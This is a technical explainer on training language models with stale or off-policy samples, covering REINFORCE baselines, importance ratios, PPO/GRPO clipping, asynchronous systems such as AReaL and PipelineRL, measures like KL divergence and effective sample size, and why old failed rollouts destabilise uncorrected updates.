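# Training language models on stale samples: off-policy reinforcement learning and asymmetric REINFORCE

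## How policy-gradient training works and where stale samples come from

Reinforcement learning trains a system on grades instead of on examples to copy. In each round of training, a language model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and an update to the model's weights makes the well-scored answers more likely. The grader can be a second model trained on human preferences, or a program that compares the final answer with the known one or runs code against its tests. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the method was first used on language models at scale in 2022 with InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model. It has since become the usual way to improve a model's mathematical reasoning and coding.

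The standard algorithms assume that the model being trained generated the graded answers with its current weights. In large training runs, this is rarely exactly true. A separate program usually generates the answers, often with weights that are one or more updates old, and the trainer may use the same answers more than once.

The *current policy*, π, is the version of the model that the trainer is updating, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The *behaviour policy*, µ, is the version that generated the responses. A *rollout* is one complete response together with its reward. Training is *on-policy* when the rollouts come from the current policy and *off-policy* when they come from any other. The *staleness* of a rollout is the number of gradient updates between generating it and training on it.

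### One training step

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is a product:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Suppose the prompt is a mathematics problem with a known answer. The model writes a group of four responses. A checker gives reward r = 1 to the two that end in the right answer and r = 0 to the other two. The reward comes only at the end of a response, so we cannot tell from it which of the hundreds or thousands of tokens helped.

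The aim of training is a higher average reward, J = Σ π(y) r(y), where the sum runs over all possible responses. Nobody can compute that sum, but its gradient has a form that samples can estimate. Since ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y),

∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = E_π[r(y) ∇log π(y)]

The vector ∇log π(y) is the direction in weight space that most quickly raises the log-probability of y. REINFORCE, which dates from 1992 and is the simplest policy-gradient rule, steps along the average of these directions, each multiplied by its reward. In practice the trainer first subtracts a number V, the *baseline*, from every reward:

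E_π[(r(y) − V) ∇log π(y)]

The difference r − V is the *advantage*. Its sign decides whether a response becomes more or less likely, and its size decides how hard the push is. With V = 0.5, the average reward of the group, the four advantages are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, and the estimated update is

¼ · [0.5 ∇log π(y₁) + 0.5 ∇log π(y₂) − 0.5 ∇log π(y₃) − 0.5 ∇log π(y₄)]

With V = 0 the failures drop out and the step only raises the two successes. With V = 1 the successes drop out and the step only lowers the two failures. These look like quite different lessons, yet on-policy they agree on average, because the baseline's contribution to the expected update is zero:

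E_π[V ∇log π(y)] = V Σ π(y) · ∇π(y)/π(y) = V ∇ Σ π(y)

= V ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero. In on-policy training, subtracting a baseline from the reward therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The baseline affects only how noisy the gradient estimate is, and trainers choose it to reduce that noise.

The cancellation needs the π(y) from the sampling to match the π(y) in the denominator. If µ wrote the responses, the factor is µ(y)/π(y) and the terms no longer add up to zero. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, write out what remains:

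E_µ[∇log π(y)] = −∇KL(µ ‖ π)

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, KL(µ ‖ π), is the average of log µ(y) − log π(y) over responses y drawn from µ. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. Subtracting a positive V from every reward therefore adds V ∇KL(µ ‖ π) to the update. This term pushes π away from the responses the old policy µ tended to write, and lowering V weakens the push.

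In a toy example, a policy has one parameter and two possible answers, one right and one wrong. Its probability of giving the right answer, p, is the logistic function of the parameter, so ∇log π is 1 − p for the right answer and −p for the wrong one. If the current policy has p = 0.8 and generated the rollouts itself, the expected update is 0.16 for every baseline V. If an older version with p = 0.5 generated them, the expected update is 0.10 with V = 0, 0.25 with V = 0.5 and 0.40 with V = 1. In this example the baseline changes only the length of the step, but with many answers and many weights it also changes the direction.

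Setting V to the average reward of the old rollouts makes the mean advantage zero over the whole prompt, but Li and colleagues point out that the same imbalance returns within the responses. A partial response that is heading towards a correct answer has a positive expected advantage, and one that has already gone wrong has a negative one. The leftover term pulls the model towards the old policy in the first case and pushes it away in the second.

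### The group baseline, the importance ratio and clipping

PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, gets its baseline from a second neural network that learns to predict the reward. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) does without that network. It samples G responses to each prompt and uses their own average:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁ … r_G)) / std(r₁ … r_G)

For rewards 1, 1, 0, 0 the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. Some versions don't divide by the standard deviation. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses one that also compares each reward with the mean of the other rewards in the group, which gives +⅔ for a success and −⅔ for a failure in this example. When all the responses to a prompt get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes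 nothing to the step.

The textbook repair for samples from the wrong distribution is to weight them. The *importance ratio* of a response is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy:

ρ(y) = π(y | x) / µ(y | x)

For any quantity f, E_µ[ρ(y) f(y)] = E_π[f(y)], because µ(y) cancels, provided µ gives some probability to every response π can generate. Setting f = (r − V) ∇log π recovers the on-policy update exactly, and the baseline V again has no effect on the expected update. The ratio for a whole response is the product of its token ratios, ρₜ = π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / µ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), and over thousands of tokens this product can become enormous or vanishingly small. Many systems therefore weight each token by its own ρₜ. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*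 that this corrects for the choice of the next token but not for the preceding text having come from another policy. GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization) instead weights the whole response by the geometric mean of its token ratios. Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) used GSPO in *Apriel-Reasoner* to train a 15-billion-parameter reasoning model.

PPO builds the token ratio into its objective and limits how much the trainer can gain by moving it. For each token the trainer maximises

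min( ρₜ Aₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ )

Here clip(·) forces the ratio into the stated range, and ε is typically 0.2. If a token had probability 0.10 when the model wrote it and its advantage is positive, the objective increases with the token's probability up to 0.12. Above that the objective is flat, so the token stops contributing to the gradient. If the advantage is negative, the objective is flat below 0.08. The minimum makes the limit one-sided, so a token with positive advantage whose probability has fallen to 0.07 still contributes its full gradient, which raises its probability. GRPO uses the same expression with its group advantage in place of Aₜ, averaged over the tokens of each response and over the responses in the group. On the first update after fresh sampling, every ratio is 1 and nothing is clipped.

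### Where stale samples come from

The oldest source of stale samples is reusing a batch. PPO usually splits a large batch of rollouts into minibatches and updates the weights after each one, so every minibatch after the first contains rollouts from an earlier version of the model. Some trainers also go over the same rollouts several times.

Generating responses for many updates at once saves time, because a graphics processor generates text efficiently only when it works on many responses simultaneously. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) measured a 7-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia H100 and found that throughput rose almost in proportion to the number of simultaneous responses, up to about 128. Spreading one small batch over more processors therefore adds little speed. With 1,024 responses per update and 32 updates per round, the model writes 32,768 responses before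 the first update. That update uses fresh responses, and the last uses responses that are 31 updates old.

Other systems generate samples with a separate *sampling copy* of the model and refresh it only occasionally. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, copy the trainer's weights to the sampler once every L updates, and the two run independently between copies. In their coding experiments, the sampler lagged behind the trainer by up to about 400 updates. Li and colleagues set a refresh interval of 64 updates but trained for only 40, so the sampler kept the initial weights throughout.

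Asynchronous generation removes the rounds altogether. Responses from a reasoning model differ greatly in length, and in a synchronous system every processor waits for the longest response to finish before training can begin. *AREAL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gave generation and training separate processors, with three quarters of them on generation. Generation runs continuously, and the trainer updates the model whenever a full batch has arrived, so one batch can hold responses from several versions of the model. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 250 training steps took 14.8 hours, compared with 41.0 hours in a synchronous version of the same system.

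AReaL limits staleness by rationing new requests. If i is the number of the current model version, B the batch size, N the count of responses generated so far and η the largest permitted staleness, the system accepts a new request only while

⌊(N − 1) / B⌋ ≤ i + η

With B = 100, i = 10 and η = 4, generation stops at response 1,500, which belongs to the batch that will update version 14, four steps ahead of the current version. With η = 0, the system becomes synchronous again. Fu and colleagues used η = 4 for coding and η = 8 for mathematics. They trained on the oldest waiting responses first and used each response once.

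A long response may still be unfinished when new weights arrive. In PipelineRL, the system of Piché and colleagues, the generating program pauses briefly, loads the new weights and continues from the same token, so the start of a response may come from a version many updates older than the one that produced its end. Although no single saved model produced the whole response, it still has a well-defined behaviour policy. Fu and colleagues prove that sampling in segments is equivalent to sampling everything from one policy that uses each version at the positions where that version was active. Importance ratios remain computable as long as the system records each token's probability when sampling it.

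AReaL also interrupts responses in this way. A language model's *KV cache* stores intermediate results for the text it has already processed. AReaL discards this cache and recomputes it with the new weights, whereas PipelineRL keeps the old one to save time. On 128 H100s, PipelineRL reached the same reward about twice as fast as a conventional system that made 32 updates per round.

A trainer can also reuse old rollouts deliberately by storing them in a *replay buffer*. Their staleness depends on how long the buffer keeps them.

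The last source is a mismatch between generation and training software, which can occur without any delay. Generation usually runs on software built for fast sampling, such as vLLM, and training on software built for computing gradients, such as FSDP. In August 2025, Yao, Liu and colleagues reported that the two can give clearly different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. For some tokens, one program gave a probability of 1 and the other gave 0. The conference version, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, describes the effect as implicitly turning on-policy training into off-policy training.

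The mismatch comes mostly from rounding. Computers store these numbers with few digits, and the two programs add them up in different orders and round at different points. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) gives a simple case: one program rounds an intermediate result to 16 bits before the next operation and the other keeps it at 32 bits, so the next operation receives different inputs even though both outputs are 16-bit numbers. Qi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the number format itself. BF16, the usual 16-bit format for training, has 7 bits of precision, and the next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078. FP16 has 10 bits and a step of about 0.001, but a much narrower range. When Qi's team switched both programs to FP16, the mismatch almost disappeared.

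The mismatch between the two programs is worse in mixture-of-experts models. Such a model sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and a tiny numerical difference can change which ones it uses, which changes everything computed afterwards. Yu and colleagues found that in an ordinary model the differences between the programs were as small as rounding would suggest. In a mixture-of-experts model most were equally small, but a minority were very large, and these became more common as the programs' routing differed at more layers. This fits the account of Qi and colleagues, since rounding error causes the routing to change.

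Not all of the mismatch is arithmetic. Li and colleagues list some plainer faults: a sampler may report probabilities other than those it drew from, or the trainer may split the decoded text into different tokens. Fixing the pipeline removes these. For what is left they give an exact split. Let π_old be the training software's probability for a token at the weights the sampler used. Then

log π(yₜ) − log µ(yₜ) = [log π(yₜ) − log π_old(yₜ)] + [log π_old(yₜ) − log µ(yₜ)]

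The first bracket measures how far the weights have moved, and the second measures the numerical difference between the two programs' probabilities. In the experiments, an 8-bit sampler produced a numerical difference of about 0.02 nats per token (a probability off by roughly 2%) throughout training. With a 16-bit sampler on old weights, the numerical difference was below 0.001 nats per token, while the difference due to the weights grew a hundredfold during training.

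### Three measures of off-policyness

All of these sources produce the same kind of gap between µ and π during training, so the documentation of verl, an open-source training library, treats them as a single problem. There is more than one way to measure the size of the gap.

The simplest way to measure staleness is to count updates. This requires no extra computation and is easy to control, but the result depends on what is counted. AReaL's η, for example, counts training steps, each of which contains several minibatch updates. A count also ignores how far each update moved the model. When Li and colleagues halved the learning rate, the weights followed the same path but took two updates to move as far as one had before. Counting updates also misses the numerical mismatch, which creates a gap between the sampling and training policies even when the count is zero.

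KL divergence measures the gap between the distributions themselves, as an average log-ratio. A third kind of measure looks at how unevenly the importance ratios are spread, usually through the *effective sample size*. For N rollouts with ratios w₁ … w_N it is

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / (N Σ wᵢ²)

The normalized effective sample size estimates the fraction of a batch that effectively contributes to the update. Four rollouts with equal importance ratios give a value of 1. Ratios of 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.29, so the four rollouts are equivalent to about 1.2 equally weighted ones.

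PipelineRL had a higher maximum staleness than any conventional run Piché and colleagues compared it with, yet its effective sample size matched that of a conventional system making only 8 updates per round. Some tokens were more than 50,000 samples old, or about 49 updates, but these were the opening tokens of the longest responses, and most tokens were much fresher. KL divergence was consistent with the effective sample size. In a separate test, the weights changed during each response over a span of 32 updates. These mixed responses stayed close to on-policy ones, while responses written entirely by the old version drifted further away with every update.

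KL divergence and effective sample size can also part from each other, since one averages the logarithm of the ratio and the other depends on its square. A two-answer example makes the difference visible:

| Probability of the two answers under µ | Under π | KL(µ ‖ π) in nats | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.65 and 0.35 | 0.047 | 0.92 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.046 | 0.29 |

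The two rows have nearly the same divergence, but in the second, the current policy favours an answer that the old policy almost never gave. That answer rarely appears in a batch, but when it does, its ratio of 50 makes it outweigh many of the other rollouts combined.

Real training runs behave more like the second row. In Li and colleagues' runs on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the effective sample size fell below one half at an average log-ratio of −0.15 per token, because most of the change was in a few tokens. If the log-ratios had followed a bell curve, this would have happened at −0.35. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) log the effective sample size and the divergence separately for a similar reason. According to Li and colleagues' account of that work, the effective sample size collapses before the divergence grows.

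Trainers usually compute both measures on responses from the old policy, so the measures reveal little about text that the old policy would never have produced. Li and colleagues tested a variant of their method that never refreshed the sampler. Two of three runs ended less accurate than the untrained model, with answers of about 26 tokens, while the divergence on the sampler's text still looked normal. The change showed up only when they measured divergence on the current policy's own responses. There, about 90% of the divergence from the initial model came from tokens to which the initial model had given a probability below one in a thousand.

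## Why fresh and varied samples became the default

Although large training runs can hardly avoid stale samples, most trainers try to minimize them. They take rollouts from the current model, or from a version as close to it as the system allows. They also tend to use each rollout only once, so that every batch contains new responses.

Pardinas and colleagues give the usual reason for using fresh samples, which is that a language model's output distribution is very sensitive to its weights, so responses from another policy can be a poor match and degrade learning. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) reason similarly in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* that because each update changes the policy, the system must generate new responses instead of reusing old ones. Yang and colleagues describe reinforcement learning for language models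 as almost entirely on-policy, a habit that *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* (2026) challenges.

### Evidence for fresh samples

Much of the evidence comes from 2024, when researchers were debating how to train models on human preferences. A preference dataset holds pairs of responses to the same prompt, each pair labeled with the response people preferred. An *online* method trains a preference model on these pairs, then has the language model write new responses for the preference model to judge. An *offline* method, such as DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), trains the language model directly on the stored pairs. Offline training is simpler and takes less compute, so researchers wanted to know whether it worked as well.

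Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared the two approaches using the same loss for both. The loss was IPO, a relative of DPO:

( β · [ log π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) ] − ½ )²

Here y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the other one and π₀ is the model before this training. The loss reaches zero when training has widened the log-probability gap between the two responses by 1/(2β), which is 5 nats at their usual β = 0.1. The online runs drew both responses from the current policy, and the offline runs took them from the dataset.

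To have a consistent judge, they trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model to stand in for human raters and relabelled four public datasets with it. The online runs had no access to this judge during training. They used a much smaller preference model trained on the same relabelled pairs as the offline runs, so they had no extra information about the judge's preferences.

The golden model then scored each trained policy by its win rate against a fixed opponent. In both online and offline runs, the win rate first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from π₀, because each run optimized an imperfect proxy for the golden model. At the same KL divergence from π₀, the online policies generally won more often, and their best win rates were higher on all four datasets. Tuning can't explain the online policies' advantage, since the team searched over settings only for the offline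 runs.

They then tested several explanations for the gap:

- **Coverage.** Online training might simply see a wider range of responses. The team saved every pair from an online run and trained an offline model on them. In the original order, this reproduces the online run. In random order, it did little better than the ordinary offline dataset, except on a dataset of chatbot comparisons.
- **Quality.** The stored responses might be too poor to learn from. But when both responses in each pair came from the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, the offline model barely improved on its starting point.
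- **Judging ability.** Offline models were better than online ones at picking the preferred response from a stored pair, yet they wrote worse responses. Among the offline runs, accuracy at this task had little correlation with win rate.
- **The loss.** The team also tried a loss that only imitates the better response in each pair. A gap remained on most datasets, but this time the shuffled online data did about as well as online training.
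- **Model size.** Policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap only slowly. With shuffled online data, it narrowed faster on two of the three tasks.

Coverage therefore fails as an explanation mainly for small models trained with the IPO loss. It explains more of the gap under imitation and in larger models.

Offline training did work better when each pair had one response from the starting model and one from an online policy after 800 updates, instead of responses from online policies after 800 and 4,000 updates. With responses from the starting model in the data, training at least begins close to on-policy.

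In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) varied staleness more directly. They sampled a batch of responses, split it into minibatches of 64 and made one update on each. With a batch of 64, every update used fresh responses. With a batch of 256, the last minibatch was three updates old. The minibatch size never changed, so differences in the noise of each update could not explain the results.

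The effect of staleness depended on which responses the reward favoured. When it favoured the shortest possible responses, which the starting model rarely wrote, PPO learned faster from fresher samples and ended with shorter responses. When it favoured the average length in the dataset, staleness made almost no difference, and some of the freshest runs with other algorithms were unstable. The team found the same pattern in a toy problem with ten-token responses. On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark built from preference data, a 1.4-billion-parameter model also earned more reward with fresher samples.

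They argue that on-policy sampling moves the policy towards a distant reward in stages. Each batch comes from a policy slightly closer to the goal, so it contains better responses to reinforce. If the starting model already writes good responses often, old samples contain them too.

Tajwar and colleagues also checked whether fresh sampling helps only because online methods make bad responses less likely as well as good ones more likely. DPO does both with stored data. When high-reward responses were unlikely under the starting model, DPO beat offline methods that only imitate good responses. Giving DPO fresh samples improved it further, so the benefit of fresh sampling is at least partly separate from the benefit of making bad responses less likely.

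### Evidence for using each rollout once

The case for using each sample only once is weaker, and some results from the same experiments count against it. In the shortest-response task, Tajwar and colleagues found that PPO did about as well with eight updates per sample as with one. A method that imitates the best of several responses improved with two updates per sample, although more reuse could hurt performance. They attribute PPO's tolerance to its limit on importance ratios. Imitation has no such limit, so repeated updates keep the policy close to the older model that generated the samples.

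In *ArCHer*, Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024) found clearer harm from a small replay buffer. They trained small language models on multi-turn tasks, including a game in which the model has twenty questions to identify a hidden city from a list of 100. Learning was unstable when the buffer held only the latest 48 rollouts, probably because the system overfitted to the few rollouts it saw repeatedly. Larger buffers made learning more stable, but beyond a certain size, further increases made no meaningful difference.

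A larger buffer makes batches more varied, but it also makes the average rollout older. The ArCHer result is therefore evidence for variety and, if anything, against insisting on freshness. It provides little evidence about stale policy gradients, because ArCHer updates the policy using newly written messages. It uses stored rollouts to train a second network that estimates the value of each message. For each policy update, the current policy writes a new message in a stored conversation, and the second network scores it. The overfitting may have been in the second network and affected the policy only indirectly.

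Variety also matters because reinforcement learning tends to reduce it. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) tracked this loss while training a Llama model and a Qwen model, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. They compared how many training questions each model solved at least once during training with how many the same model before this training solved in the same number of samples. The model in training was ahead at first but eventually fell behind.

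The model's answers also became less varied, even on questions it had never solved. This is surprising because GRPO's advantages on those questions were all zero, which left only a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and that penalty should preserve variety. Song and colleagues conclude that as the model concentrates on a few answers to the questions it can solve, it also gives fewer different answers to the rest. Questions that need a rare answer then become harder to solve by repeated sampling.

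Song and colleagues trained fully on-policy, so the loss they measured occurred even with fresh samples. Reusing samples might make it worse, since each further update on a success favours the same answer again.

### How far the evidence reaches

A fixed preference dataset is a poor proxy for rollouts that are a few updates old. Tang and colleagues took their stored pairs from outside sources and trained the starting model to imitate those responses before the comparison, so the dataset resembled samples drawn once from the initial policy and never refreshed. Their online runs lasted 4,000 updates, whereas a typical asynchronous system has a lag of a few training steps.

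The shuffled data is also an odd comparison. Because the order is random, early in training the policy receives responses from a much later version, and late in training it receives responses from near the start. An ordinary queue or replay buffer supplies only responses from earlier versions.

Tang and colleagues also shuffled the online data to varying degrees, which is closer to real staleness. Performance stayed about the same with a little shuffling and dropped only when the shuffling became substantial. They concluded that on-policy sampling does not have to be exact.

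Fresh samples may matter more in mathematics and coding than in these preference experiments. Tang and colleagues scored new responses with a learned preference model, which became less accurate as the policy moved away from the preference model's training data. A program that checks answers doesn't lose accuracy in this way, so it can grade each new response reliably. Tang and colleagues note that online learning has a clear advantage when the true reward is available.

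In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) tested whether data from other models adds anything that a model's own responses lack. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models with DPO and varied only the source of the preference pairs. The "on-policy" pairs came from the model as it was before DPO, so strictly speaking, they too became stale as soon as training began. The "off-policy" pairs came from other models, ranging from GPT-4 to small open ones.

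Training the Llama model on its own responses instead of the other models' responses raised its win rate by 5.7 percentage points on mathematics and 7.0 on coding, but lowered it by 2.9 points on creative writing and 3.3 on personal recommendations. An equal mixture of the two, with the same total number of pairs, worked best overall. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, after correction for response length.

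| Source of the training pairs | Tülu 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 8.5% | 24.4% |
| Other models | 14.2% | 27.9% |
| The model before DPO | 15.2% | 27.3% |
| Half from each | 20.6% | 29.4% |

The other models write differently from Llama, so Li and Khashabi tested whether greater variety explained the gain from mixing by making the Llama model's own responses more varied. Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 3, which makes unlikely tokens more common, lowered the win rate from 26.9% to 26.2%. Asking the model explicitly for different responses lowered it to 21.4%, worse than with no preference training. The extra variety came with lower-quality responses. Mixing helped more when they kept only the best 40% of the other models' pairs, which suggests that much of the benefit came from quality.

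These results show that the current policy is not always the best source of training data, even when the number of pairs is the same. They do not show that stale rollouts help, because a stronger model's response can contain things that an old version of the same model would never write.

### The cost of fresh samples

Yang and colleagues give a practical reason for the on-policy habit, which is that language models can produce fresh samples relatively easily. A model only has to run forward to generate a rollout, whereas classical reinforcement learning needs resource-intensive interaction with an environment to collect new data. Even so, generating fresh samples takes most of the time in many training runs.

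In *History Rhymes* (2025), generation took 91% of the total time for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model, with responses of up to 16,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens or more, the share exceeded 95%. In one step, the first processor to finish spent about 76% of the generation phase waiting for the others.

The share of step time spent generating responses depends heavily on their length. Gholipour and colleagues collect earlier measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and over 90%. In their own synchronous runs, where responses were shorter, generation took 49%, rising to 58% with longer reasoning.

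These shares determine how much time reuse could save. If generation takes 85% of the time, making two updates from each rollout cuts the average time per update by about 42%. Reuse then saves time overall if the average update makes more than about 58% as much progress as one on fresh samples. If generation takes 49%, the saving is only about 25%, and the average update must make at least 76% as much progress to break even.

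## How old failures destabilise an uncorrected update

The simplest way to train on stale samples is to apply REINFORCE as if the current policy had generated them. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) calls this "naive" REINFORCE and traces its instability to the failed samples.

Suppose a success earns +1, a failure earns −1 and there is no baseline. (Apart from the length of the step, this is the same as rewards of 1 and 0 with V = 0.5.) The expected update is then the gradient of

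Σ_successes µ(y) log π(y) − Σ_failures µ(y) log π(y)

The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the sum over successes has a maximum. It reaches that maximum when π gives all its probability to the successes, in the same proportions as µ. The failure part has no maximum, because −log π(y) grows without limit as π(y) approaches zero. Training can therefore keep increasing this objective by making a single failure less and less likely, even if the successes become no more likely.

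The average reward gives no such incentive. If a failure's probability was 0.3 under µ and is now 0.001 under π, moving that last 0.001 to a success would raise the average reward by only 0.002. The objective above, by contrast, gains about 0.69 each time the failure's probability falls tenfold, however small it already is.

### A push that does not fade

A model computes a score, or *logit*, z for each option and turns the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function, π(y) = exp(z_y) / Σ exp(z_j). For simplicity, suppose each complete response has its own logit. Training on one sample of a failed response y with advantage −1 then lowers z_y by the learning rate times 1 − π(y) and raises every other logit z_j by the learning rate times π(j).

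The expected push also depends on how often the failure appears in the data. For the failure in the example, the expected push on its own logit is

off-policy: 0.3 × (1 − 0.001) ≈ 0.3

on-policy: 0.001 × (1 − 0.001) ≈ 0.001

The off-policy push is stronger than the on-policy push by a factor of µ/π, or about 300. When training began, with π = µ, both were 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The on-policy push then faded because the model rarely generated the failure any more, while the off-policy push grew slightly because the old data contain the failure as often as before.

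An uncorrected update can also make the policy prefer a good response to a better one. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three actions whose rewards are 0, 0.8 and 1. The behaviour policy chooses them with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, so the average reward is 0.58. With that average as the baseline, the update pushes the three logits by −0.174, +0.132 and +0.042. The policy converges to the second action, although the third has a higher reward, because the old data contain the second six times as often.

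### How the push reaches other responses

If every response had its own logit, driving a failure's logit towards minus infinity would do little harm, since a failure should be unlikely anyway. But a language model has logits only for the next token, and it computes all of them from the same weights.

Some of the damage comes from the softmax alone. Ren and Sutherland (2024) describe a "squeezing effect" in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. When training penalises one token, much of the probability that moves goes to the token that was already most likely. The effect is worst when the penalised token was already unlikely. The table shows the effect for a vocabulary of four tokens after one step with a learning rate of 1.

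| Probability before the step | After penalising the 0.001 token | After penalising the 0.700 token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.700 | 0.799 | 0.594 |
| 0.200 | 0.139 | 0.280 |
| 0.099 | 0.062 | 0.125 |
| 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.0011 |

Penalising the unlikely token lowers its probability by less than 0.001 but raises the top token's by almost 0.1, nearly all of it taken from the two middle tokens. Penalising the likely token raises the probability of every other token. Fresh failures consist mostly of likely tokens because the model has just generated them, while old failures increasingly contain tokens that earlier updates have already made unlikely.

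Shared weights spread the push further. If a small step lowers log π(y₁) along its gradient, another response y₂ changes by approximately

Δ log π(y₂) ≈ −η ∇log π(y₁) · ∇log π(y₂)

where η is the learning rate. The more the two gradients overlap, the more y₂ falls along with y₁. Ren and Sutherland illustrate the same mechanism with a network that reads handwritten digits: training it on a 4 also raises the probability of the label "4" for similar-looking 9s.

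A failed solution often shares its format and several correct steps with a successful one. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that, in GRPO with eight responses per question, the likelihood of correct responses rose least, or fell, on questions where the incorrect responses were partly right.

Repeatedly training a model against old failures can therefore also suppress ordinary, useful text. Probability shifts to whatever was already most likely, which Ren and Sutherland suggest may make the model repeat the same phrases. In Le Roux and colleagues' experiments on school mathematics, most responses from the model trained with naive REINFORCE eventually lacked a recognisable final answer.

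In preference training with DPO, even the preferred response often becomes less likely, which Ren and Sutherland attributed to squeezing. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) proves that this drop cannot happen in the simple linear model they analysed, because the upward push on the preferred response offsets the squeezing. A full explanation must therefore also include changes in the network's internal representations of text.

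### Evidence that failures cause the collapse

In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) removed samples to test which ones cause collapse. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 1,024 updates on each set of rollouts and allowed importance ratios up to 5, far above the usual limit of 1.2. The model improved quickly and then collapsed. Before the collapse, the average importance ratio of tokens in failed rollouts fell sharply, whereas in stable runs it stayed close to 1.

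They then looked for tokens in failures whose ratio had dropped below a tiny threshold, such as one in ten thousand. Removing only those tokens from the update did not prevent the collapse, but removing the tokens after the first of them did. GRPO multiplies each token's gradient by its own ratio, so a heavily suppressed token already has little influence. The tokens after it may have ordinary ratios and still affect the update, even though the current policy would almost never write the text leading up to them. Naive REINFORCE has no ratios, so it leaves both kinds of token at full strength.

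Failures can also dominate the update when they supply most of the tokens. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *BAPO* that tokens with positive advantages were a minority and contributed less to the loss than tokens with negative advantages. One reason is that models write longer responses to difficult questions, which they more often get wrong. When Xi's team relaxed clipping to admit more unlikely tokens from failures, performance fell and the model's output lost variety faster. Admitting more unlikely tokens from successes improved performance.

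Old successes can also do harm. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports more stable training in some settings after dropping failures that had become much less likely under the current policy, while keeping all successes. *CARM* (2026) tested this one-sided rule on a 9-billion-parameter model, using a different measure of staleness. Dropping only stale failures gave 60.3% on AIME, a mathematics competition, while dropping stale successes as well gave 75.6%.

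### The baseline as a pull towards or away from old data

Le Roux and colleagues rewrite the loss that naive REINFORCE minimises as a sum of KL divergences. With a baseline V it is

L(π) = C + R⁺ KL(µ⁺ ‖ π) − R⁻ KL(µ⁻ ‖ π) − V KL(µ ‖ π)

Here R⁺ is the sum of µ(y) r(y) over the successes, and µ⁺ is the distribution of old successes, weighted by reward. R⁻ and µ⁻ are the same quantities for failures, with |r(y)| in place of r(y). C does not depend on π. The formula follows from the loss −Σ µ(y) (r(y) − V) log π(y), because the average of −log π over any fixed distribution q equals KL(q ‖ π) plus a constant.

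Minimising this loss pulls π towards the old successes and pushes it away from the old failures. The last term is the baseline's leftover effect on stale samples, described earlier. It pushes π away from µ when V is positive and pulls π towards µ when V is negative.

For rewards of ±1, let p be the share of successes under µ. The baseline term then splits between successes and failures, and apart from a constant the loss becomes

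p (1 − V) KL(µ⁺ ‖ π) − (1 − p)(1 + V) KL(µ⁻ ‖ π)

With rewards of 1 and −1, a baseline of V = −0.5 gives each success a weight of 1.5 and each failure a weight of 0.5. Failures then have less influence, but the loss still has no lower limit. The failure term disappears only at V = −1, or at V = 0 if the rewards are 1 and 0. Le Roux and colleagues conclude that to guarantee stability, the baseline generally has to equal the lowest reward, which amounts to discarding the failures. In simple cases the policy can still settle even though the loss has no lower limit, and Asymmetric REINFORCE relies on this when it sets the baseline slightly below the average reward.

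### Early stopping and KL penalties

At the first update π equals µ, so naive REINFORCE takes the correct on-policy step. A trainer can stop and generate new responses before the old failures have too much influence on the update. Le Roux and colleagues describe early stopping as another way of partly ignoring failures, but it also cuts short learning from the successes. Early stopping gives up much of the saving from reusing responses, and the trainer has to guess when to stop.

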